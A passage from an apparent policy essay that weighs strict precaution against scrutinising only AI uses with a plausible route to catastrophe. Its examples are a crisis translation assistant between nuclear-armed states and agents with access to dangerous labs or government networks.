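One response is precaution, which requires the people who want to use the tool to show that it won't contribute to a catastrophe. There is a good moral argument for this, because a catastrophe can't be reversed and most of its victims would have had no say in the programme and gained nothing from it.

However, applying precaution strictly would rule out any action, because nobody can prove that there is no such small chance. The 1,000 people the programme would have saved each year would die. The same reasoning also counts against doing nothing, because withholding a tool that helps India and Pakistan check rumours might make nuclear war slightly more likely, and nobody can prove otherwise.

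The other response is to limit this kind of scrutiny to uses with a plausible route to catastrophe. Somebody has to write down the steps in that route, and each one should have happened before or depend on a well-understood mechanism. This is very hard to do for a Hausa chatbot that explains how to treat diarrhoea, but easy for an assistant that translates messages between nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The assistant could translate a conditional warning as a threat, one side could move its missiles, and the other could interpret the movement as preparation to attack.

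This approach can miss a route to harm nobody has imagined. It also examines one use at a time, but thousands of harmless projects may together help fund an industry whose most advanced systems are dangerous. An aid agency can do little about either problem. Developers and governments are better placed to look for dangers in the underlying technology. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) proposes responsible innovation as a first step.

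The more workable rule is to look for a plausible route to catastrophe and take precautions with the few uses that have one. These include tools for crises between nuclear-armed states, systems that help people work with dangerous viruses, and agents with access to military or government networks. In such cases, the safer choice often has few drawbacks. Two foreign ministries can use human translators for a few urgent messages, and a laboratory can keep an agent off the internet. If the safer choice would lead to many deaths, the people responsible should publish their reasoning and have outsiders look for a route they have missed.
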